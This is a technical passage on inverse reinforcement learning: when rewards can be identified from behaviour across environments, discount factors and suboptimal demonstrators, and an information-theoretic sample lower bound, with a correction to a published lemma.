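Two arbitrarily chosen environments often satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. A grid of 100 cells also satisfied the condition when the chance of a random move was 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

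When only the discount factor changes, the condition becomes the one Cao and colleagues found for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. That condition fails in periodic environments, such as a grid where the agent can never stay put. The 100-cell grid meets the condition only because an agent at the edge can bump into the wall and stay in place.

The rank test is less reliable when the transition probabilities are estimates, because random errors can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the largest singular value of the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about $2.5\,\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes roughly four times as much data.

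### What no environment can reveal

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather, or the time of day for the worker who alternates between days and evenings. Adding any function of the exogenous variable to the reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent expects to collect the same extra amount whatever it does. A farmer's choices can show that the farmer prefers to work indoors when it rains, but not whether the farmer likes rain.

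The result holds even if the exogenous variable affects the rest of the state and its probabilities differ between environments. It does not apply if the agent can influence the variable in at least one environment. If the farmer could move to a drier region, the decision would reveal something about the value of rain.

Restricting the reward in advance can also help. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, with exogenous productivity and 400 states. They observed the firm in two environments that differed in how volatile productivity was, but the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, including the constant, because no weighted sum of the three is constant. If the true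 reward also depends on something else, however, the recovered reward will be unique but wrong.

### Transfer without full identification

We can predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward if every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives the right policy there. For example, we do not need to know the farmer's taste for rain to predict how they would respond to a new crop or subsidy.

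Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank test. They add the new environment to the matrix as if the observer had watched an agent there too. This introduces $n$ unknown values, so the rank must rise by at least $n$. If it rises by exactly $n$, the extra equations only determine the new values, and watching the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. All compatible rewards then lead to the same noisy policy there. If the rank rises by more than $n$, some reward that fits the observed behaviour leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

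The investment model passes this test for a third environment with far more volatile productivity, even though its unrestricted reward is not identifiable. Another experiment used a grid where wind from four directions pushes the agent, with different wind probabilities for each agent. Adding more than four agents did not narrow the reward further, and the remaining ambiguity did not affect the policy under new wind probabilities. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on how many values the exogenous variable can take.

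Rolland and colleagues also ask whether behaviour at two discount factors in one environment is enough to predict behaviour at any third. It is if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action gives the same probabilities for the resulting state. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the prediction also worked on a grid, where moves commute except at the edges. But the condition can't simply be dropped, because they found an example with two non-commuting actions where the prediction fails.

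These tests show whether transfer is possible with perfect data. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how estimation errors carry over from the environment where an expert was observed (the source) to the one where a new policy will be used (the target). They observe only one source, so they fix the unknown values with a normalisation that specifies the average reward of a known policy in each state. If those averages are wrong, better estimation won't correct the predictions, just as it wouldn't with a wrong reference action.

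The obvious procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it in the target. To find the reward, the observer has to solve an equation of the form $q=u+\gamma Pq$, where $u$ is known and $P$ describes the source under the known policy. A fitted solution $\hat q$ usually leaves a discrepancy $b=u+\gamma P\hat q-\hat q$. It therefore falls short of the true solution by exactly

$$q-\hat q=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}b,$$

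and this shortfall goes straight into the reward used for planning. Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together instead. They show that the joint solution includes this correction automatically, up to smaller terms. Errors in the estimated transitions of either environment remain, and they caution that the joint method can still do worse in some finite samples because it solves a larger problem.

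They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, assuming a known reward for giving no treatment. With 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policy barely fell, from 0.171 to 0.168. Better value estimates help predict how well a treatment policy will do, but in this test they rarely changed which treatment to choose.

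### When the discount factors are unknown

The results on changing the discount factor all assume that the observer knows both factors, and a mistake about one of them can go unnoticed. Suppose the two-state agent gets 2 for being in state 1 and discounts at 0.5 and then 0.9, but the observer thinks the second factor is 0.7. The log-odds of action 1 rise from 1 to 1.8. The observer divides this increase by 0.2 instead of 0.4, gets a value difference of 4, and infers a reward of 4 for being in state 1 and −1 for taking action 1. Under the assumed discount factors, this reward reproduces both policies exactly. But after the rewiring, at $\gamma=0.5$, it predicts action 1 with probability 0.05, whereas the agent takes it with probability 0.27.

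Observing more agents would not expose the mistake in this example. An agent with true discount factor $\gamma$ behaves as an agent with discount factor $(1+2\gamma)/4$ would under the wrong reward. This value always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the observer can always find a plausible discount factor to explain the agent's behaviour.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this problem for rewards that depend only on the state reached. They show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that fits all the policies, or exactly one up to a constant, which may not be the true one. Finding no reward is better, because the observer can then tell that there is a mistake. This becomes more likely with more agents, since each agent adds more equations than unknowns.

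Yao and colleagues found that two agents were not enough to identify the discount factors in their simplest test problem. Every pair of factors they tried gave a unique reward that fitted both policies, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With three agents, they tried all combinations of factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true factors fitted in each of their three test problems. This is encouraging, but the tests used exact policies. With estimated policies, no reward fits perfectly, and the observer has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate.

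Exactly optimal agents reveal less about their discount factors. A simple extension of Ng and Russell's linear programme can assign the same factor to several agents with different policies. Yao and colleagues' improved version avoids this, but in the simplest problem it estimated the three factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates correctly rank the agents by how far ahead they plan, but do not match the true values.

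### Experiments on an exactly optimal agent

For exactly optimal agents, a second environment usually narrows the set of compatible rewards without reducing it to one, because each choice gives only an inequality. Amin and Singh compensate for this by letting the observer choose the environments. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, includes the reward's scale, its additive constant and the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything. Experimental ambiguity comes from not having put the agent in a situation where two candidate rewards lead to different behaviour.

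If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's algorithm removes all the experimental ambiguity in a state-only reward, up to any desired accuracy. It needs only two actions and has two stages.

**Finding the best and worst states.** The experimenter pairs up the $n$ states. In each pair, action 1 stays put and action 2 moves to the other state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. The experimenter can test all the pairs in one environment, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. After about $\log_2 n$ environments, only one candidate is left. Finding the worst state takes about $\log_2 n$ more.

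**Measuring the others.** The best and worst states now become permanent. In every other state, action 2 stays put, while action 1 is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent gambles, then

$$\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}\ge R(s),$$

and if it stays, the inequality is reversed. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ by binary search, separately for each state but in the same environments. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the reward of state $s$ is 1 minus the value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches.

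Earlier, an observer who saw an agent always go to state 1 could not tell the rewards $(1,0.9,0)$ and $(1,0,0.9)$ apart. In the first stage, the agent chooses between states 2 and 3, which distinguishes the two rewards. If the reward is $(1,0.9,0)$, the observer then finds in the second stage that an agent in state 2 gambles only when the chance of ending up in state 3 is below 0.1.

Estimating every state's reward to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ environments. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, that is around 20. The guarantee excludes constant rewards, since the algorithm would treat an indifferent agent's arbitrary choices as preferences. Unlike Komanduru and Honorio's method, the algorithm needs no margin, because it assumes the agent notices even the smallest difference in value. A real agent would probably choose erratically near the switching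 point, where the binary search needs reliable choices.

Few experimenters can set transition probabilities at will, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments, such as a psychologist who can only move the walls of a mouse's maze. A mouse that always runs to location $x$ might also like $y$, but less. By lengthening the route to $x$, the psychologist can find when the mouse switches to $y$. If it chooses $y$ at 4 steps over $x$ at 11, and its discount factor is 0.8, then $y$ is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, as much as $x$.

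For this setting, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that chooses, at each round, the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the compatible set, whatever the agent does. An observation removes less volume the later it comes, because earlier ones may already have excluded the same rewards. Amin and Singh use these diminishing returns to prove that the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to remove almost as much volume.

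Amin and Singh tested their method on 10-by-10 mazes with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They chose several mazes to shrink the set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, and report that this was effective for identifying the reward. They could not compute the greedy choice of maze exactly, so they approximated it by sampling mazes and rewards. When they used only one maze, the largest error in any cell's reward stayed above 5, even in the best result across 100 random mazes and ten penalty weights for Ng and Russell's programme.

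*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops the same idea for transfer. Its method first cycles through all available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee covers transfer to any transitions, and its rate does not depend on the number of available environments. In experiments, choosing environments this way substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

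### Demonstrators known to be worse

Less skilled demonstrators can supply extra evidence if the environment can't change. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch test drivers and young talents as well as professionals. They assume that one demonstrator is exactly optimal and that the observer knows, for each of the others, an upper limit $\xi$ on how much value it loses from any starting state.

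Each such limit adds linear constraints to the formula for compatible rewards. Whenever a worse demonstrator takes an action that the expert never would, it loses that action's penalty $\zeta(s,a)$. Its total loss is the sum of these penalties, weighted by how often it incurs them, so

$$\sum_s N(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le\xi,$$

where $\pi'$ is its policy, $\zeta$ is zero for actions the expert uses, and $N(s)$ is its expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ from a given start. There is one such inequality for each starting state.

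In the two-state example with a state-only reward and $\gamma=0.5$, suppose the worse demonstrator always takes action 2. Its loss is $R(1)-R(2)$ from either state. If the observer knows that the loss is at most 1, the half-plane $R(1)\ge R(2)$ shrinks to the strip

$$0\le R(1)-R(2)\le 1.$$

This excludes $(2,0)$ but keeps $(1,0)$, $(5,4)$ and $(0,0)$. An upper limit on a demonstrator's loss can only rule out rewards under which the loss would exceed that limit. Ruling out the zero reward requires a lower limit, as in the comparisons between trajectories.

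The most informative demonstrators are therefore those that behave very differently from the expert but lose little. One that copies the expert adds nothing. With rewards between 0 and 1, knowing only that a demonstrator's loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or some larger limit, also adds nothing, since no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Poiani and colleagues also show that using this evidence requires more data when the worse demonstrators act very randomly, because the observer has to estimate their policies too.

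*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps every reward under which each demonstrator loses no more than its stated limit $\epsilon$, measured as a discounted average per step. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and always shrinks it if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha/z$, where $z$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used and $\alpha$ is the share of its discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs.

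A reward of $1/z$ on each pair already used and zero elsewhere, which sums to 1 as the paper requires, shows why. The earlier demonstrators always earn the maximum under this reward, so it belongs to the old set. The new demonstrator earns $\alpha/z$ less than the maximum, which exceeds its limit, so the new set excludes the reward. If 20 pairs are already used and the new demonstrator spends half its time on other pairs, the limit must be below 0.025 for this to hold.

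A smaller set is useful only if the remaining rewards favour the right behaviour. The paper measures this by the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward in the set. One bound on this loss is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits on their losses are small. Another needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but requires that each reward under which the optimal policy does badly is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit. The limits must then be close to the demonstrators' actual losses, so the observer has to know fairly precisely how bad each demonstrator is. Limits that are too low can exclude the true reward.

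In experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each new demonstrator in the first case knew one more shortcut than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. The optimal policy's loss under the learned reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all twenty. In the second case, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and no two knew the same one, yet the loss still fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method that pooled all the data reduced the loss only from 0.564 to 0.550 in the second case, because it assigns reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

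The same pattern appeared when five demonstrators each taught a small language model to use one of five arithmetic tools and gave wrong answers with the other four. The learned model ranked a fully correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would achieve.

These results came from combining the compatible set with a rule for picking one reward from it. The rule compares the demonstrators with a much worse baseline policy, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues did in 2024. If the demonstrators' limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance. That may work in practice, but the guarantees hold only if the final limits don't exclude the true reward.

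## Counting distinguishable rewards to prove a sample lower bound

Extra environments and demonstrators reduce the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. When data is limited, the number of samples a learner needs also matters. Komanduru and Honorio's theorem on β-strictly separable problems gives only an upper bound on that number for one particular method. In 2021, they proved a lower bound of order $n\log n$, below which every method fails on some problem.

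### A learner who always answers zero

If success means returning a reward under which the observed policy is optimal in the true environment, a learner needs no samples. It can always return the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it.

A useful lower bound therefore needs a stricter definition, and the natural one requires the reward to make the observed action strictly better than every other action in every state. This excludes zero, constant and all other degenerate rewards.

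It also has to restrict the rewards to functions of the state. If rewards could depend on actions, the learner could assign 1 to the observed action and 0 to the rest. That reward makes the observed action strictly best in every environment, so the learner again needs no data.

With both restrictions in place, the proof needs an ensemble, which is a finite collection of problems built so that no reward succeeds in more than one of them. A learner that returns a successful reward has then in effect identified the problem. Finding a successful reward therefore takes at least as many samples as identifying the problem.

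Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe choosing such a collection as something of an art, because the requirements conflict. The collection should contain many problems, similar enough that the data barely distinguish them but different enough that a good answer to one is a bad answer to the others.

### Fano's inequality

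Fano's inequality turns the size of the ensemble into a limit on how often a learner can be right. Choose one of $M$ hypotheses uniformly at random and call it $V$. The learner sees some data and makes a guess $\hat V$, which is wrong with probability $P_e$. Then

$$P_e\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log M},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data, a measure of how much the data reduce the learner's uncertainty about $V$. Before seeing anything, the learner has uncertainty $\log M$.

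To prove the inequality, we bound the uncertainty about $V$ given the guess. Learning whether the guess is right removes at most $\log 2$ of this uncertainty. After that, uncertainty remains only if the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, and it is then at most $\log M$. The uncertainty given the guess is therefore at most $\log 2+P_e\log M$. It is also at least $\log M-I$, and combining the two bounds gives the inequality.

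For a small numerical case, take 1,024 hypotheses and data that consist of yes-or-no answers. Measured in bits, the initial uncertainty is 10 and each answer supplies at most 1, so after $N$ answers

$$P_e\ge1-\frac{N+1}{10}.$$

With four answers, the learner is wrong at least half the time. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies at most 0.53 bits, and the learner needs at least eight answers to bring its error rate down to one half.

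The inequality can be far from tight. Four perfectly reliable answers have only 16 possible outcomes, so the learner can name at most 16 of the 1,024 hypotheses and is wrong at least 98% of the time, while the inequality gives a lower bound of only 50%. With four hypotheses or fewer, the inequality never gives a bound above 50%, even when the learner has no data, although a blind guess among four is wrong 75% of the time.

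Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for cases where one answer is acceptable under several hypotheses. If no answer is acceptable under more than $N_{\max}$ of them, $\log(M/N_{\max})$ replaces $\log M$. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) develops the same idea for estimates that only have to be within some distance of the truth.

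This version of the inequality gives no lower bound on the error if the zero reward counts as a success. Zero is then acceptable in all $M$ problems, so $N_{\max}=M$ and the uncertainty to resolve is $\log 1=0$, however large $M$ is.

### One policy in many environments

In Komanduru and Honorio's construction, every problem has $n$ states and two actions, and the agent always takes action 1. Action 1 leads from any state to each state with probability $1/n$. Only the transitions of action 2 differ between problems.

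Making action 1 uniform simplifies the condition for optimality. If the agent deviates to action 2 once, it changes the probabilities of the next state. It then returns to action 1, which scatters it uniformly again, so nothing after the next state depends on the deviation. For a state-only reward, the vector of extra visits is just the difference between the two transition rows, and action 1 is optimal when

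$$\big(P_1(j)-P_2(j)\big)\cdot R\ge0\qquad\text{for every state } j.$$

The discount factor no longer matters, except for the positive factor $\gamma$ that cancelled when we first derived the inequalities.

As before, adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal behaviour. Removing constants leaves a space of $n-1$ dimensions, in which each problem's compatible rewards form a cone. The designer of the ensemble wants many cones that do not overlap, and can choose the cones first and then work out the transitions that produce them.

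With three states, the remaining space is a plane. Twelve points spaced evenly on a circle around the origin form the corners of a 12-sided polygon, and the rays from the origin through these corners divide the plane into 12 wedges. Each wedge becomes the compatible set of one problem. For each of the wedge's two edges, we subtract from the uniform row a short vector that is perpendicular to the edge and points into the wedge. Each subtraction gives a row of transition probabilities for action 2. A reward then satisfies the inequalities exactly when it lies in the wedge.

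A reward in the interior of one wedge lies in no other wedge, so it makes action 1 strictly optimal in only one of the 12 problems. The zero reward lies at the tip of every wedge, so it makes action 1 optimal in all 12, but only tied with the other actions.

The same construction works in higher dimensions. The points on the circle become a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere in which any two are separated by an angle of at least $\theta$, measured from the origin. The sides of the polygon become facets, the flat faces of the solid whose corners are these points. The construction divides any facet that is not already a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) into simplices. Each facet and the origin define a cone, and the centre of the facet gives the direction of that problem's reward.

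A cone has $n-1$ walls, one for each corner left out, but action 2 needs $n$ rows, so Komanduru and Honorio use one wall twice. They give the walls' normal vectors the same length $\varepsilon$, which must be small enough to keep every probability non-negative.

The illustration uses four states, and its code consists of the 12 corners of an icosahedron, whose 20 triangular faces give 20 problems. More points give more problems but narrower cones, and in a narrower cone every reward is closer to a wall. The length $\varepsilon$ controls how much action 2 differs from uniform, and so how informative each sample can be. The shape of the cone then controls the margin β.

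### The simplex case

The simplest ensemble uses $n$ points, the fewest possible, because a solid in $n-1$ dimensions has at least $n$ corners. Spacing these points equally on the sphere gives a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three states and a regular tetrahedron for four. The simplex has $n$ facets, so the ensemble contains $n$ problems.

In problem $i$, action 2 moves a small probability $h$ from another state to state $i$. If the agent is in state $j\ne i$, the probability comes from state $j$. If the agent is in state $i$, the transitions are the same as those from one of the other states.

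For three states and $h=0.1$, the transitions of action 2 in problem 3 are

$$P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.233&0.333&0.433\\0.333&0.233&0.433\\0.233&0.333&0.433\end{pmatrix}.$$

Compared with a uniformly random move, action 2 makes state 3 more likely and either state 1 or state 2 less likely. The agent never takes it. The inequalities are

$$0.1\,\big(R(1)-R(3)\big)\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1\,\big(R(2)-R(3)\big)\ge0,$$

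so a compatible reward must rank state 3 lowest. In general, a reward makes action 1 strictly better in problem $i$ exactly when state $i$ is strictly the worst state. Only one state can be strictly worst, so no reward succeeds in two problems. The reward $-1$ for state $i$ and 0 for the others does succeed in problem $i$, with a lead of $h$ in every state. It has L1 norm 1, and no other reward of that norm has a larger margin, so $\beta=h$.

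Excluding constant rewards would not have been enough. Under a reward of 1 for state 1 and 0 for every other state, the other states tie for worst, so action 1 is at least as good as action 2 in every problem except problem 1. With 100 states, a learner that always returns this reward succeeds in 99 of the 100 problems without any data, if ties count as success.

Komanduru and Honorio set $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt{2n(n-1)}$, which makes $h$ just over $1/(2n)$, or half of what a state has to give away. They conclude that every method is wrong at least half the time if the number of samples $m$ satisfies

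$$m\le(n-1)\left(\tfrac12\log n-\log2\right)\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n-1)}}\right)+1.$$

The right-hand side grows like $n\log n$. For $n=100$ it is about 47. For $n=7$ it is only 1.4, because Fano's inequality is weak with few hypotheses. "Wrong at least half the time" is an average over the ensemble, so a method may do better on some problems if it does worse on others.

### Checking the margin

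The proof of this result contains a mistake. To show that its problems are separable, Komanduru and Honorio need the reward in the centre of a cone to be far enough from the walls. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the cosine of the angle between that reward and the vector at right angles to a wall. For a code of minimum angle $\theta$, it states that this cosine is at least

$$\frac{2\sin(\theta/2)}{\sqrt{2(n-2)\big(1+(n-2)\cos\theta\big)}}.$$

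In the regular simplex, $\cos\theta=-1/(n-1)$. Substituting this value turns the expression into

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-2}},$$

which is greater than 1, whereas no cosine can be. For three states, it is 1.73.

The true value is easy to calculate in the simplex case. The vector at right angles to the wall points in the direction $e_j-e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The reward points in the direction $\tfrac1n\mathbf1-e_i$. Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, so the cosine is

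$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n-1)}}.$$

This is 0.87 for three states and approaches 0.71 as $n$ grows.

The error is a reversed inequality between two distances. One is the distance from a corner of a facet to the opposite wall. The other is the height of the facet, meaning the distance from that corner to the opposite side. The wall contains that side and extends beyond it to the origin, so the distance to the wall is at most the height, but the proof treats it as at least the height.

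For a facet with edges of equal length, the lemma in effect gives the tangent of the angle between the reward and the wall, but the margin depends on the sine. In the three-state triangle, that angle is 60 degrees, with a tangent of 1.73 and a sine of 0.87. The lemma also fails slightly for the icosahedron in the paper's illustration, where the angle is about 21 degrees and the lemma gives 0.38 instead of the true value of 0.36.

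### Recovering the bound by direct calculation

The $n\log n$ result still holds despite the faulty step, because we can calculate the margin directly in the simplex case. There, the best reward of norm 1 has a margin of $h=\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ in every state. The printed lemmas give $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is no larger than $h$ when there are at least four states, so the problems are at least as separable as the paper states.

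We still need to limit the information in each sample, and for this we use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q, it is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. Scarlett and Cevher list a convenient bound, by which the mutual information is at most the largest divergence between any hypothesis's distribution of the data and a single reference distribution of our choice.

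A uniform next state is a good reference here. In every problem, each row of action 2 has one entry of $1/n-h$, one of $1/n+h$, and $1/n$ everywhere else. Its divergence from uniform is

$$D=\frac1n\Big[(1-nh)\log(1-nh)+(1+nh)\log(1+nh)\Big].$$

With $h=1/(2n)$, this is $0.262/n$ nats (the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). Divergences add up along a trajectory, so $m$ observed transitions of action 2 supply at most $0.262\,m/n$. Transitions of action 1 supply nothing, as they are the same in every problem. Fano's inequality then gives an error of at least one half whenever

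$$m\le3.8\,n\left(\tfrac12\log n-\log2\right).$$

The right-hand side is about $1.9\,n\log n$ for large $n$, and it is 615 for $n=100$. A learner who chooses actions at random would need twice as many samples in total, since half of them would be wasted on action 1.

The printed figure of 47 is lower because Komanduru and Honorio use a general limit on the divergence between two rows. That limit is valid, but it covers the worst arrangement of rows within distance $\varepsilon$ of uniform. The actual rows differ from uniform in only two entries, one larger and one smaller, and carry about a thirteenth as much information as the limit allows.

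Using earlier outcomes to choose which state to test next doesn't help a learner with a simulator. The divergence from uniform is the same in every row, so each transition of action 2 supplies at most $D$ of information, whichever state the learner tests.

No argument can prove a lower bound of higher order than $n\log n$ for this ensemble, because a simple method succeeds with order $n\log n$ samples. The method is to take action 2 repeatedly, count how often each state comes next, and report the most frequent as the worst. State $i$ comes next with probability $1.5/n$, and every other state with probability at most $1/n$. To distinguish state $i$ from all the others, each state must come up a number of times proportional to $\log n$, which takes order $n\log n$ samples in total.

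### Using exponentially many problems

If the ensemble could contain exponentially many problems, $\log M$ would be of order $n$ instead of $\log n$, and the lower bound would rise to order $n^2$ with $\varepsilon$ unchanged. This is the reason for using spherical codes, since constructing $n$ equally spaced points takes little of their theory.

For a fixed acute angle $\theta$, the largest possible code grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018) explain the classical argument in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*. If a code has as many points as possible for its angle $\theta$, then caps of angular radius $\theta$ around its points must cover the whole sphere, because any uncovered point could be added to the code. The number of points is therefore at least 1 divided by the share of the sphere that one cap covers, and that share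 shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. At 60 degrees, each extra dimension multiplies the guaranteed number of points by about 1.15.

A solid with many corners also has many facets. *Face enumeration on simplicial complexes* (2015) describes a theorem by Barnette about solids whose facets are all simplices. For a given number of corners, the ones with the fewest facets are stacked, which means that we can build them by gluing simplices together. In $n-1$ dimensions, each new corner hides one facet and creates $n-1$ others, a net gain of $n-2$. A solid with $N$ corners therefore has at least

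$$(n-2)N-n(n-3)$$

facets. Komanduru and Honorio print $(n-1)(n-3)$ as the last term, which would give the icosahedron 21 faces instead of 20. This slip has no effect on the rate.

The problem with the margin is more serious. The code only keeps its points at least $\theta$ apart, so its facets may have irregular shapes. If every facet had edges of equal length, the earlier mistake would hardly matter for a large code, because the angle between a reward and the walls of its cone is small, and the tangent of a small angle is close to its sine.

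An irregular facet can be almost flat even though its corners are far apart. For example, four points near the corners of a square, with two opposite ones lifted slightly, form a tetrahedron with long edges but almost no height. A cone over such a facet is very thin, so all the rewards in it are close to a wall and the margin is tiny. Lemma 3.1 uses the height of a regular simplex for every facet. The printed argument doesn't exclude thin facets, so it doesn't establish that the ensemble contains exponentially many problems with margin β.

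The two printed corollaries avoid this difficulty by setting the number of problems to $n$. The large-code formula would not apply to them anyway, because it holds only for a fixed angle below 90 degrees. The points of a regular simplex are slightly more than 90 degrees apart, so the cosine is negative and the formula gives a negative number of points.

A simpler way to get a large ensemble is to give each problem its own ranking of the states from best to worst. In the $j$th state, action 2 moves probability $h$ from the state ranked $j$ to the one ranked $j+1$, and the last state has the same transitions as the first. Action 1 is strictly optimal only if the reward ranks the states in that order, so no reward fits two rankings. There are $n!$ rankings, a number that grows faster than exponentially in $n$. The rows still have one raised entry and one lowered entry, so each sample gives no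 more information than before. Replacing $\log n$ by $\log n!$ in the direct calculation gives a bound of order $n^2\log n$. For 100 states, the bound is about 69,000 samples instead of 615.

The margin β is much smaller in these problems, about 0.000002 compared with 0.005 in the simplex case, because the reward has to descend through 100 distinct levels while its absolute values sum to 1. The extra samples are needed to learn a complete ranking instead of just the worst state.

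### Experiments with five methods

Komanduru and Honorio compared their prediction with five methods in random environments with 7 states, 7 actions, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta\approx0.0032$, scoring success as in their earlier tests. The methods were their own linear programme, Ng and Russell's, a multiplicative-weights algorithm for apprenticeship learning, Bayesian IRL with a Laplacian prior, and an IRL method based on Gaussian processes.

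For small margins, they use a second version of their result, with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{n-2}\,\beta$. Every method is wrong at least half the time if

$$m\le\frac{\tfrac12\log n-\log2}{2n(n-2)\beta^2}\left(1-n\sqrt{n-2}\,\beta\right)+1.$$

This threshold is about 372 samples for the values in the experiment. All five methods succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was below or near it, and those that improved did so only well above it.

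A second experiment, with $\beta\approx0.0056$, compared only the paper's method and Ng and Russell's. The text gives 5 states and 5 actions, but the caption gives 7 of each. The threshold is about 115 samples in either case, and the results followed the same pattern as in the first experiment.

These results are consistent with the lower bound but give it little support. The theorem concerns the hardest problems in a special ensemble, where action 1 is uniform and action 2 barely differs from it. It implies nothing about random environments with seven actions. The failure of five methods also does not rule out that another method would succeed.

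The methods' poor results with only 372 samples are also unsurprising. There are 49 state-action pairs, so each is observed seven or eight times, which is little data for estimating the probabilities of seven possible next states. A predicted threshold several times higher might have fitted the results just as well.

### How far apart the bounds are

The direct calculation also improves the version for small margins. When $nh$ is small, the divergence $D$ is close to $nh^2$, and $h=\beta$, so every method is wrong at least half the time if

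$$m\le\frac{\tfrac12\log n-\log2}{n\beta^2}.$$

This is roughly $2(n-2)$ times the printed bound. With 7 states and $\beta=0.0032$, it rises from 372 to about 3,900 samples.

The table compares these lower bounds with the upper bound from Komanduru and Honorio's earlier paper. It uses the upper bound's full constants with $\gamma=0.1$, a failure probability of one half and the most favourable value, $1/n$, for the chance $\alpha$ of reaching each state from the start.

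| Problem size | Printed lower bound | Lower bound from direct calculation | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 states, 7 actions, $\beta=0.0032$ | 372 | 3,900 | 1 billion |
| 100 states, 2 actions, $\beta=0.005$ | 47 | 615 | 340 billion |

(The printed bound of 47 is for almost the same 100-state environments, but the paper assigns them a smaller β.)

The gap between the lower bound, $n\log n$, and the upper bound, $n^2\log(nk)$, is much wider than the factor of about $n$ between their rates, because the upper bound's rate treats $\beta$ as a constant and the problems behind the lower bound have $\beta=1/(2n)$. Substituting this into $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ gives order $n^4\log(nk)$, and the factor $1/\alpha$ raises it to $n^5\log(nk)$.

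The lower bound grows with $n$ only because the margin shrinks. If we keep β at 0.0032, the simplex ensemble gives a bound of about 3,900 samples for 7 states but only about 1,500 for 100. With 100 states, each next state has a probability of only 0.01 under action 1, so an extra 0.0032 is easier to detect than with 7 states, where the probability is 0.14.

Part of the gap comes from the upper bound, whose proof allows errors in the transitions to build up over many steps. This accounts for a factor of about 180 in the 100-state case. In this ensemble, errors in action 2's rows do not build up, because action 1 makes the next state uniform again. The upper bound also uses a general inequality for estimated frequencies that does not account for how small the probabilities are. After $N$ observations, a frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt N$, but one near 0.01 has a standard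 error of only $0.1/\sqrt N$, so it needs 1/25 as many observations for the same absolute accuracy.

The lower bound might be improved too. In the simplex ensemble, action 2 favours the same state wherever the agent is, so a learner can pool samples from all the states. A learner can't rely on this in general. The ensemble of rankings prevents such pooling, and its bound is about a hundred times higher for 100 states. The best possible method could need any number of samples between the two bounds.

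### The samples pay for learning the transitions

The agent behaves identically in every problem of the ensemble. It always takes action 1, which always leads to a uniformly random state. A record of its steps, however long, has the same distribution in all $n$ problems and contains no information about which problem is the true one, so the lower bound is not the number of demonstrations an observer needs.

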